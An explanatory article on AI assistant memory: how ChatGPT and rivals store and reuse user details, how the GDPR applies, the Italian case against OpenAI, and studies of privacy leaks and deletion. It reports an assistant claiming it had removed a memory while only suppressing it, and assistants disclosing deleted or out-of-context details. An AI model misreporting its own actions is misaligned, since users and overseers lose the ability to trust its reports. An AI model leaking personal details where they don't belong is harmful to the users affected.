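# Privacy advocates and regulators on AI assistant memory

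## What AI assistants remember and which privacy rules apply

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers requests written in ordinary language. Assistant memory is any mechanism that lets such a program use information from earlier conversations in a new one. Someone who mentioned a gluten allergy in March can ask for a restaurant in June and get gluten-free suggestions without mentioning the allergy again. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024 and expanded it in April 2025 from a list of short notes to all of a user's past conversations. Privacy scholars, civil-society groups and data-protection authorities (the public bodies that enforce data-protection law) have criticised how assistants store and reuse what people tell them. Some memory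 features reached the EU and the UK later than other places.

### How a detail gets from one chat into another

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, which Loomba and Leong (2026) wrote for the law firm ZwillGen, explains that an AI assistant almost never learns from each user, although the word "memory" suggests it does. The assistant uses a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer fixed during training. Telling the assistant something doesn't change these weights. Instead, the application around the model stores text and gives it back to the model.

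Suppose a user writes that she has started taking an antidepressant and asks about side effects. The provider stores the conversation. Software then writes a short note, such as "user takes medication for depression", or summarises and indexes the chat so it can be searched later. Weeks later, she opens a new chat and asks which cold remedy to buy. The system searches its stored data for relevant information, finds the note, and sends it to the model with her question. The model uses both to answer, so its reply can include a warning about a drug interaction she didn't ask about.

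Many systems search stored items by meaning rather than by matching words. They convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about cold remedies can therefore bring up a note about antidepressants. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-society group, also describe a technique called user modelling, in which a second AI model condenses a person's habits and apparent preferences into a long string of numbers. The assistant uses this string alongside the person's request. Nobody can read the string like a note, and Sampson and Bogen warn that it can be hard even to establish which characteristics it captures.

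ChatGPT's memory system has moved away from discrete notes. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the first version wrote notes only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue like "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes became outdated, since a note about an upcoming trip would remain unchanged after the trip ended. OpenAI replaced this system with a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews many past chats and keeps rewriting a combined picture of the user, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement that the trip took place. The process also picks up details that the user mentioned in passing and never asked it to keep.

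OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists several inputs besides past chats: saved notes, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), uploaded files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can also use remembered details in its web search queries, for instance by adding a location or a diet to a restaurant search.

### Five things that people call memory

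Within a single chat, the application sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new message. This material is called the context, and Sampson and Bogen compare it to sticky notes. Context alone does not carry over to a new conversation, so it falls outside assistant memory as defined above.

A saved memory is a short note about the user that the assistant stores and the user can list and delete. Chat-history memory draws on past conversations, and there is no full list of what the system has drawn from them. OpenAI offers a memory summary but describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A "Sources" panel under some answers shows which chats, notes or emails contributed, though it too may be incomplete. A user can therefore check whether a saved memory mentions her medication. If chat-history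 memory has picked it up, she may see it in the summary or in an answer, but its absence from the summary is little evidence that the system doesn't have it.

Providers also keep logs of conversations, whether or not the assistant uses them again. ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it has already removed identifying details from them or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. One such legal reason arose when The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, made a demand that led to a court order on the retention of user data. OpenAI said it would comply while challenging the order.

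Training, finally, does change the model's weights. The developer uses conversations to improve its models, and what a model learns this way is far harder to locate than a database entry. Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It can use remembered information as well as chats. The settings for training and memory are separate, so a person can turn off either one and leave the other on. Even after opting out of training, someone who rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down may submit the entire conversation for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces.

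### What each control does

Users have to clear each of these stores separately. The table lists the main controls in ChatGPT as of late 2026. It draws on the help pages already named and two others from OpenAI, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise answers | Past chats and existing saved memories |
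| Turns off only "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses the note | The chat where the detail first came up; possibly a log of the note, for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears from the account at once, and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
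| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the detail less often | The detail, in its original source |
| Uses a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories and does not go into training | Possibly a copy, for up to 30 days |

To remove the note about her medication, the user has to delete both the note and the chat in which she mentioned the drug, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI warns that if she only turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history.

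In 2024 OpenAI described ChatGPT's temporary chat as a conversation that would not use memory. Now the user chooses before the first message between a personalised version, which can draw on existing memories, and an unpersonalised one, which cannot. If the user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may use it for memory and training if those settings are on. Whatever the user chooses, and even with memory and personalisation off, ChatGPT may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety purposes in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations.

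### OpenAI's reasons, and its policy on sensitive details

When it introduced memory, OpenAI gave two reasons for it: users would not have to repeat themselves, and answers would fit them better. Its examples included a teacher who always plans 50-minute lessons and a parent who wants a birthday card for a toddler who loves jellyfish. The 2026 post adds a diver who asks what to buy for "my photography setup" and gets suggestions for parts that fit his camera, instead of the long generic checklist produced without memory.

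OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests, its newest system does better than its predecessors at recalling relevant facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. These tests measure whether the assistant uses remembered details correctly. The preferences category includes instructions like not bringing up a certain person again, but none of the tests addresses whether the system should have stored the details.

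Some of the larger benefits of memory come from the most sensitive information. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reported that a user asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why assistants would be less helpful if they refused to remember any health information.

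OpenAI's stated policy in 2024 was to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked for it. The company also told Fortune (2024) that it had designed memory, then a list of notes, to refuse data such as passwords and passport numbers. The current help page has no comparable assurance and includes a warning that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if users share it. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of November 2026 covers an optional feature that connects medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT. Under the notice, conversations using those accounts can create memories for future chats if memory is enabled. This does not flatly contradict the 2024 policy, because users choose to link their records, but linking records is not quite the same as asking ChatGPT to remember what they contain. In *What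 does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found 12,112 saved memories among 766 users who donated their data. Most of the memories were mundane, and a small fraction were sensitive.

### The legal terms, applied to one note

The main EU law that applies to AI assistant memory is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes its text. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, under the same title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The note "user takes medication for depression" illustrates each of the main terms.

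Personal data is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The note qualifies because it is stored in an account linked to a name or an email address. The European Commission proposed narrowing this definition in November 2025, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed in October 2026 to defend the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

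The note also falls under the special categories of data in Article 9, which include data on health, religious belief, political opinion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and "processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storage and retrieval. For an assistant, the most obvious exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Others cover care by professionals under a duty of secrecy and emergencies in which the person cannot consent.

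Every use of personal data, sensitive or not, needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The three that matter here are consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests where the user's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. Under its *Europe privacy policy* of August 2026, OpenAI relies mainly on contract and legitimate interests to personalise ChatGPT, and on consent to use past chats to personalise advertisements. Neither an ordinary service contract nor legitimate interests would be enough for the medication note, because neither is among the exceptions in Article 9. The company would also need one of those exceptions, such as explicit consent, and it is at least debatable whether a user who types a sentence about her antidepressants has explicitly consented to its reuse months later.

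Under purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. If ChatGPT stored the note to give safer answers about medicines, using it to choose advertisements would be a new purpose. Unless the user consented or a specific law allowed it, the company would have to decide whether the new purpose was compatible with the original one, considering factors such as the link between the two, the setting in which she shared the detail, its sensitivity and how the new use could affect her.

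Data minimisation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, so its effect depends heavily on how broadly the company states that purpose. The note is plainly unnecessary for formatting meeting minutes but arguably necessary for checking drug interactions. If the stated purpose is "personalisation", almost any fact about a person could count as relevant.

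Two further principles become relevant as time passes. Under storage limitation, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, so a note that stays until the user deletes it becomes harder to justify once her treatment has ended. The note is also wrong by then, and the accuracy principle obliges the company to take reasonable steps to correct or erase it. OpenAI's background rewriting could help correct the note, provided the user tells the assistant she has stopped treatment.

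Article 25(2) requires data protection by default. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how far it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. An assistant that writes the medication note without being asked would have to meet that test. The article does not mention memory features or explicitly require them to be off by default.

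The GDPR also gives the user rights over the note. The right of access (Article 15) entitles her to a copy of it, not just a summary that may omit details, and to an explanation of its purpose and likely storage period. The right to correction, which the GDPR calls rectification, lets her have "takes medication" changed to "took medication" once that is true. The right to erasure lets her have the note deleted on any of several grounds, for example if it is no longer necessary or if she withdraws the consent the company relied on, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. The company normally has one month to act on a request and can extend that by two more in complex cases. These rights apply to her data regardless of which menu it appears in, so one request can cover the note, the chat it came from and whatever the background process has since made of them.

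## Delayed releases in Europe and the Italian case against OpenAI

OpenAI held back several of ChatGPT's memory features in Europe, so users there got them later than Americans did. There is no public evidence that a regulator had banned them. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its use of Italians' data, but ChatGPT could not yet remember anything between conversations. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million for other conduct, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026.

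### How long Europe waited for memory

On 29 April 2024, OpenAI gave saved memory to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, except those in Europe and Korea. It promised to add both "soon", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI gave no reason for leaving them out. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT Plus expands memory feature, excludes Europe and Korea* (2024) gave privacy laws "such as GDPR" as the likely cause, but this was an inference. The GDPR doesn't protect people in Korea, so it doesn't readily explain the exclusion there, although Korea has a strict privacy law of its own.

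ChatGPT's memory feature had reached all users in the EU and Korea by about 5 September 2024, after a gradual two-week release, according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT memory now available in EU along with minor macOS app updates* (2024). European subscribers had waited four months for it. TestingCatalog also reported that Google had just released a similar Gemini feature, Saved Info, and then rolled it back. The report did not link the rollback to Europe or privacy law, so it is weak evidence that Google faced the same difficulty.

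Chat-history memory followed on 10 April 2025 for paying users. This time OpenAI left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the exclusion and added that Liechtenstein should give him a call, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember All Of Your Old Conversations*. OpenAI said these places required additional regulatory reviews, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations* on the news site AiNews. The company said it would bring the feature there eventually but set no date.

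It is unclear who would conduct the reviews. The GDPR does not generally require approval before launch. Under Articles 35 and 36, a company planning high-risk processing must assess the risks itself, and it must consult the data protection authority only if it cannot reduce them enough. OpenAI's "reviews" could therefore mean anything from advice by outside lawyers to talks with a regulator. The mention of reviews does suggest that European law contributed to the 2025 delay, whereas in 2024 such a link was guesswork.

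In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one European subscriber argued that the company could have complied with the GDPR by collecting less data, asking for meaningful consent and offering real deletion. Instead, the user wrote, OpenAI had "blanket-disabled the feature for an entire continent" and was still charging full price.

Four weeks later, on 8 May 2025, OpenAI began releasing chat-history memory to paying users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, with the feature off until the user enabled it. Elsewhere it came on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled. LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced the next day that the European release was complete. This gives the complaint some support, because a setting that is off by default is not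 hard to build, and OpenAI could perhaps have offered one in April. But the reviews may have led the company to choose that default. The user also suspected that OpenAI was afraid of being held accountable under European law, but offered no evidence for this.

Free users got a lighter version, which recalled only recent chats, from 3 June 2025. This time the release was not delayed in Europe, but the default setting was different there. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) explained that Europeans saw a prompt asking whether to enable the feature, while users elsewhere with memory turned on got it automatically.

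In June 2026 OpenAI released its newest memory system, which continually revises its description of the user, to paying users in the United States first. Everyone else had to wait, so the delay was not specific to Europe. Two later features, however, were initially unavailable in Europe in particular. Computer History records what a user does in selected Mac apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It is off by default everywhere and requires memory. Dots are agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user and keep working between conversations. The dates below come from OpenAI, except that TestingCatalog reported when saved memory reached Europe, and Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives the date for dots' arrival there. The table also includes custom instructions because they were an early example of a feature reaching Europe later.

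| Feature | First release | Release in Europe | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions (Plus) | 20 July 2023 | 21 August 2023 | One month |
| Saved memory (Plus) | 29 April 2024 | About 5 September 2024 | Four months |
| Chat-history memory (paid plans) | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025, off by default | Four weeks |
| Chat-history memory (free plan) | 3 June 2025 | 3 June 2025, after a prompt | None |
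| Computer History (Pro) | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | One week |
| Dots (Pro) | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Nine weeks |

European users waited longest for saved memory, although it is the easiest of these memory features to inspect. They waited a quarter as long for chat-history memory. If legal risk alone had set the schedule, saved memory might have had the shorter wait. OpenAI may have reused work from the first release, or the difference may reflect staffing and priorities that have little to do with privacy.

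### What the Garante accused OpenAI of

The Italian case began with a bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The regulator cited the breach and wider concerns about OpenAI's legal basis, openness with users and lack of age checks. OpenAI responded by suspending ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended its order and gave OpenAI a list of changes to make, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT then returned to Italy.

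The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. The campaign was supposed to teach the public how ChatGPT works and what rights people have over their data, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the alleged violations in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026):

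- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach (Article 33).
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data (Articles 5(2) and 6).
- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).
- It had no system for checking users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1)).
- It did not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

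None of these allegations concerns memory across conversations. The Garante sent its formal notice of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024, more than two weeks before OpenAI began testing memory. The feature did not reach the EU until late that summer. The breach exposed titles of stored conversations, but ChatGPT kept those conversations as ordinary chat history and did not use them to answer later questions. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's report of its client's victory, also dates the alleged problems to ChatGPT's early days.

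So neither the fine nor its annulment shows whether ChatGPT's memory feature is legal.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision, including the order to run the campaign. It examined only OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

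That argument relied on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company handles personal data across several EEA countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case and cooperates with the others. A company with no establishment in the EEA has no lead authority, so each national authority can act on behalf of its own residents. OpenAI had no EEA establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Garante was entitled to step in the following March.

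OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EEA establishment and so became the company's lead authority. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and did not issue its decision until November.

The Garante accepted that Ireland was now responsible for any ongoing violations and sent it the relevant documents. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before 15 February 2024, because the rules in force at the time of a violation should govern it. The court rejected this argument, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to the opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in another country while a case is pending,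 the case moves to that country's authority. Only a final decision settles which authority is competent, and the Garante had not made one by February 2024.

Much of the dispute was about the Board's statement that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing violations. The Garante read this as leaving finished violations with the original authority, but the court took "mainly" to mean "not only". The court also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine a violation and decide whether it had ended before it could tell which authority could judge it. As for the rules in force at the time, the court noted that the law had stayed the same and only the company's situation had changed, since it now had an office in Ireland.

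Other European authorities had opened their own investigations of OpenAI and passed their files to Ireland after February 2024, which the court treated as further support for its reading. The one-stop-shop rule has exceptions for cases that affect people in only one country and for urgent temporary measures, but the court found that neither applied. A national authority could still act quickly against a memory feature it considered dangerous if it could show urgency.

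The court decided that the Garante lacked the power to act, so it had no reason to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now" and mentioned no appeal.

### The case passes to Ireland

The allegations are now a matter for the Irish authority, which had not ruled on them as of June 2026. It would also take the lead in most disputes about ChatGPT's memory within the EU. Under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the Irish subsidiary is the controller, the company legally responsible for personal data, for users in the EEA and Switzerland. If someone in Milan complained to the Garante about what ChatGPT remembered, the Garante would normally pass the complaint to the Irish authority. The UK is outside this system, and its own authority can act alone.

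Critics doubt that Ireland will act quickly. PPC Land cites a January 2025 ruling in which the EU's General Court rejected the Irish authority's refusal to investigate a May 2018 complaint about how Meta handled sensitive data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has also said that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. That figure is low partly because companies were contesting billions of euros in court. By July 2024 Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines, more than any other country. The record suggests that an Irish decision on OpenAI could come slowly and carry a large fine, and that OpenAI could then contest it for years.

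### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The rules may change before Ireland decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The most important amendment for AI assistants is a new article that would make it much easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data for AI.

The EU's data-protection authorities supported this article in February 2026 provided that it came with safeguards, but they opposed many of the other proposals, according to Agence Europe (2026) and noyb's *Digital Omnibus*. In an April draft, the member states opposed the article altogether. But on 21 October the Council of the EU, which is made up of the member states' governments, approved a text that included the article, now numbered 88bis.

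This text is not yet law. It falls under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, according to the file number on the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Written comments/suggestions from Member States* (2026), so the European Parliament, which was still undecided in October, must also agree to it.

According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the approved article would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". Companies would not need consent, and the article would cover people who had never been their customers and chats written decades ago. The text mentions the user's right to object and the company's duty to put the law into practice, but noyb says both already apply. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded the group, called the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans".

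The change could affect ordinary use of ChatGPT's memory less than that phrase suggests. OpenAI already relies partly on legitimate interests to personalise answers. The new article would make that choice harder to challenge, because users and regulators could less easily argue that the user's interests came first. It could matter more if a provider wanted to train a new model on old conversations or use them in a new product.

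Schrems also said that companies could use all the data they had collected "with almost no limits". That claim seems too strong if only the legal basis changes. Purpose limitation, data minimisation and the stricter rules for health data are separate requirements, and they would still apply unless the final law loosened them too.

The Commission presents the package as a simplification that would keep a high level of protection. Its supporters say the current rules are costly and unclear. PPC Land reported that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in September 2025 that the GDPR makes data about 20% more expensive for European firms than for American ones. It also reported that regulators disagree deeply about which legal bases can support the training of AI models. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that regulators'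 "maximalist readings" of the law had made reform necessary. In June, before the member states approved the October text, it said they were weakening the reform and giving those same regulators more room to interpret it.

noyb disputes the economic argument. Most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with the American giants, it says, so permission to use old data would mainly help firms such as Google and Meta that already hold a great deal of it.

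The Italian case partly supports the supporters' argument. Three years after the Garante's first order, OpenAI still had no ruling on whether it had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. Article 88bis could settle that question for future cases, but it would not have prevented the dispute over whether the Italian or Irish regulator should decide the case, which led to the fine being overturned.

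## Why privacy scholars and civil-society groups object

Privacy scholars and civil-society groups have criticised assistant memory directly, whereas the Italian case did not address it. They object that memory mixes details people share in separate parts of their lives, that assistants store many of these details without being asked, and that companies may later use them for other purposes or lose control of them.

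### Details that reach the wrong person

In January 2026, Google announced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Later that month, Joshi and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier* that such features combine information that people had kept separate.

Privacy scholars and civil-society groups point out that people tell a doctor, an employer and a friend different things. A general-purpose assistant takes part in all of these conversations and may keep what it learns in one store. A later request can retrieve any part of that store, so a detail can reach someone the user would never have told. Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, imagines a person who uses one tool to draft work emails, interpret blood tests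 and plan a budget. She asks what would stop the tool from using all of that information when it negotiates with a life insurer on the person's behalf.

Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains how an AI assistant's memory can violate privacy even if every fact in it is true and nobody hacked anything. The theory holds that each setting has norms about which flows of information between people are appropriate, so facts aren't simply public or private. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which applies the theory to AI assistants, describes a flow by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the "transmission principle", or the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality.

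Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a pasta recipe and mentions that she takes an antidepressant that can react dangerously with aged cheese. She expects the assistant to use this fact to choose a safe recipe. A month later, she asks it to draft a letter to her employer asking to start work later. The assistant finds the saved note and writes that her medication makes mornings difficult. The letter would now share the same information about her with her employer, which she never agreed to. An assistant might include the detail because it could make the letter more persuasive.

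She can delete the sentence before she sends the letter. But she may miss it if she only skims the draft, and she has no chance to delete it if an AI agent sends the letter for her.

Keeping all memories separate would also have drawbacks. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, argue that agents are useful only if they can collect and act on memories of their users. For example, an assistant that books a work dinner should know about the user's diet.

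Developers can limit the mixing without giving up memory. An assistant can retrieve only the items relevant to a request, and some products, including Anthropic's Claude, can keep a separate memory for each project. Selective retrieval might not help with the letter, because a note about medication is relevant to a request for a later start. Separate projects would help only if she had thought to put recipes and work letters in different ones.

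### Tests of what models disclose

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold back details that don't belong in a message. Researchers at Meta invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked models to write messages on their behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a loan officer or an employer's benefits department. GPT-5 decided which details were necessary and which were inappropriate for each message while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed.

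Some of the leaks closely resemble the letter to the employer. One message to a financial aid office mentioned a man's increased dose of blood-pressure medication, and one to a benefits department included a divorce case number.

The headline scores range from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25%. Each model wrote every message five times, and a detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a detail in any one message, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A typical detail was inappropriate in about 130 of the messages a model wrote, so a leak rate of just 0.2% per message would produce a score of about 23%, close to GPT-5's. GPT-5's score doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a given secret, but someone who lets an assistant write all their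 letters for years has good reason to care about the cumulative risk.

GPT-4o leaked the least but included only 44% of the necessary details, compared with 58% for Qwen. Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced its leaks but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. That seems too strong, since GPT-5 included 57% of the necessary details, almost as many as Qwen, with far fewer leaks. However, GPT-5's score may be slightly inflated, because it also supplied the labels.

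The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers also put every memory into the prompt, so the test can't show whether selective retrieval helps. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did test retrieval. It used 288 fictional histories in which no single conversation gives the secret away but several together do. For example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and the code used to book it in another. In a third, the user comes across a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The model then had to do an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, that didn't require the secret.

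Given the full history, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, revealed the whole secret in 22.9% of cases. With six memory systems that each retrieved at most five items, the rate fell to between 5.9% and 13.9%. Selective retrieval therefore partly answers Joshi and Bogen, but it also introduced some new leaks. With one system, the model revealed the secret in 40 cases, and in 15 of those it had kept the secret when it saw the full history. A filter that checks each note for sensitive content would have difficulty catching these cases, because each note is harmless by itself.

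Training can make a model much better or much worse at protecting personal details. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's score on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same model without it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it more likely to share details where they don't belong. There is less evidence about the effect of keeping memories separate. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), earlier research had not examined whether grouping memories by subject affects what models disclose.

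### Memories that nobody asked for

Another objection is that users don't control the picture an assistant builds of them, because the system selects which parts of what they type to keep. This applies even if a detail never leaves the conversation between user and assistant. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and provides the most detailed evidence for it.

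One study examined data from 80 people who had used their GDPR right of access to get their ChatGPT data and then donated it to research. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of memories | How they identified it |
|---|---|---|
| No request to remember | 96% | No words such as "remember", "store" or "note that" in the user's message |
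| Personal data | 28% | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition |
| Special-category data | 7% | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition |
| Psychological information | 52% | GPT-4o looked for mental states such as desires, beliefs and emotions |
| Grounding in what the user said | 84% | Overlap between the memory's words and the user's history |

The 96% figure is probably a little high, because a keyword search misses requests like "from now on, answer in French". But the researchers found only 84 requests, and even if they had missed three for every one they found, more than 80% of the memories would still be unrequested.

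The figures for personal and special-category data are less reliable. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. On psychological information, the model agreed with them 93% of the time. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the participants were unusually heavy users. The study also covers only saved memories, which OpenAI has since replaced with its background process.

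Most of these memories repeat or summarise what the user said, although critics often describe them as inferences. Word overlap is a crude way to measure this, so Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable and fairly innocuous guess. Others are more intimate, such as a note that a user fears failure, especially when making major career decisions. The objection to storing information without asking is stronger than the objection to guessing it.

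OpenAI can reply that its help pages tell users ChatGPT may save details without being asked, and that asking permission each time would be tiresome. Most memories are also mundane, as Garimella found in a much larger sample. But although only 7% of the memories contained special-category data, 54% of participants had at least one such memory, and 35% had one about their health. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy of not proactively remembering sensitive information.

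### Why 28% is too low

Columbia Journalism Review reported that 28% of memories contained information the GDPR classifies as sensitive. The correct figure is 7%. The 28% is meant to be the share containing personal data of any kind, and is almost certainly much too low.

The GDPR defines personal data so broadly that even "User likes Nirvana" qualifies, because it describes an identifiable account holder. More than half of the memories in the study described participants' wishes, beliefs or other mental states, and it is hard to see how those would not relate to the participants. GPT-4o seems to have looked mainly for identifying details such as names. Even a note about a novelist's fictional character could count, since it records what the novelist is working on.

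People probably have the right to access, correct and erase nearly all saved memories about them, even trivial ones. The stricter rules for special-category data apply to far fewer memories.

### What users can't see or delete

Users have some control over an unwanted memory, even one they never asked for, if they can find and delete it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users have this control. In June and July 2026, they created two fictional users with about 83 personal details each and had them chat with five AI assistants about everyday tasks, never asking the assistants to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats, checked each assistant's visible memory and asked the assistant about every detail.

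ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. ChatGPT's visible memory contained only 40% of the details, about half of what it had stored. Gemini and Copilot showed none of what they had stored. Claude did best here, since direct questions revealed no more than its visible memory did.

Next, the researchers deleted the memories as well and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 24%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase deleted chats, so some of these details may have disappeared later, but a user who deletes a memory presumably expects the assistant to stop using it at once. The test covered only two fictional users with free accounts, though the differences between companies suggest that better deletion is possible.

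Bogen had made a similar complaint. In her team's tests, an assistant sometimes said it had removed a memory but, when pressed, said it was only suppressing it. A reader who tried this with ChatGPT couldn't reproduce it, and what a chatbot says about its own workings is weak evidence. Jarin and colleagues have stronger evidence because they checked for specific facts that the assistant could hardly have guessed.

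### Later use by advertisers, developers and courts

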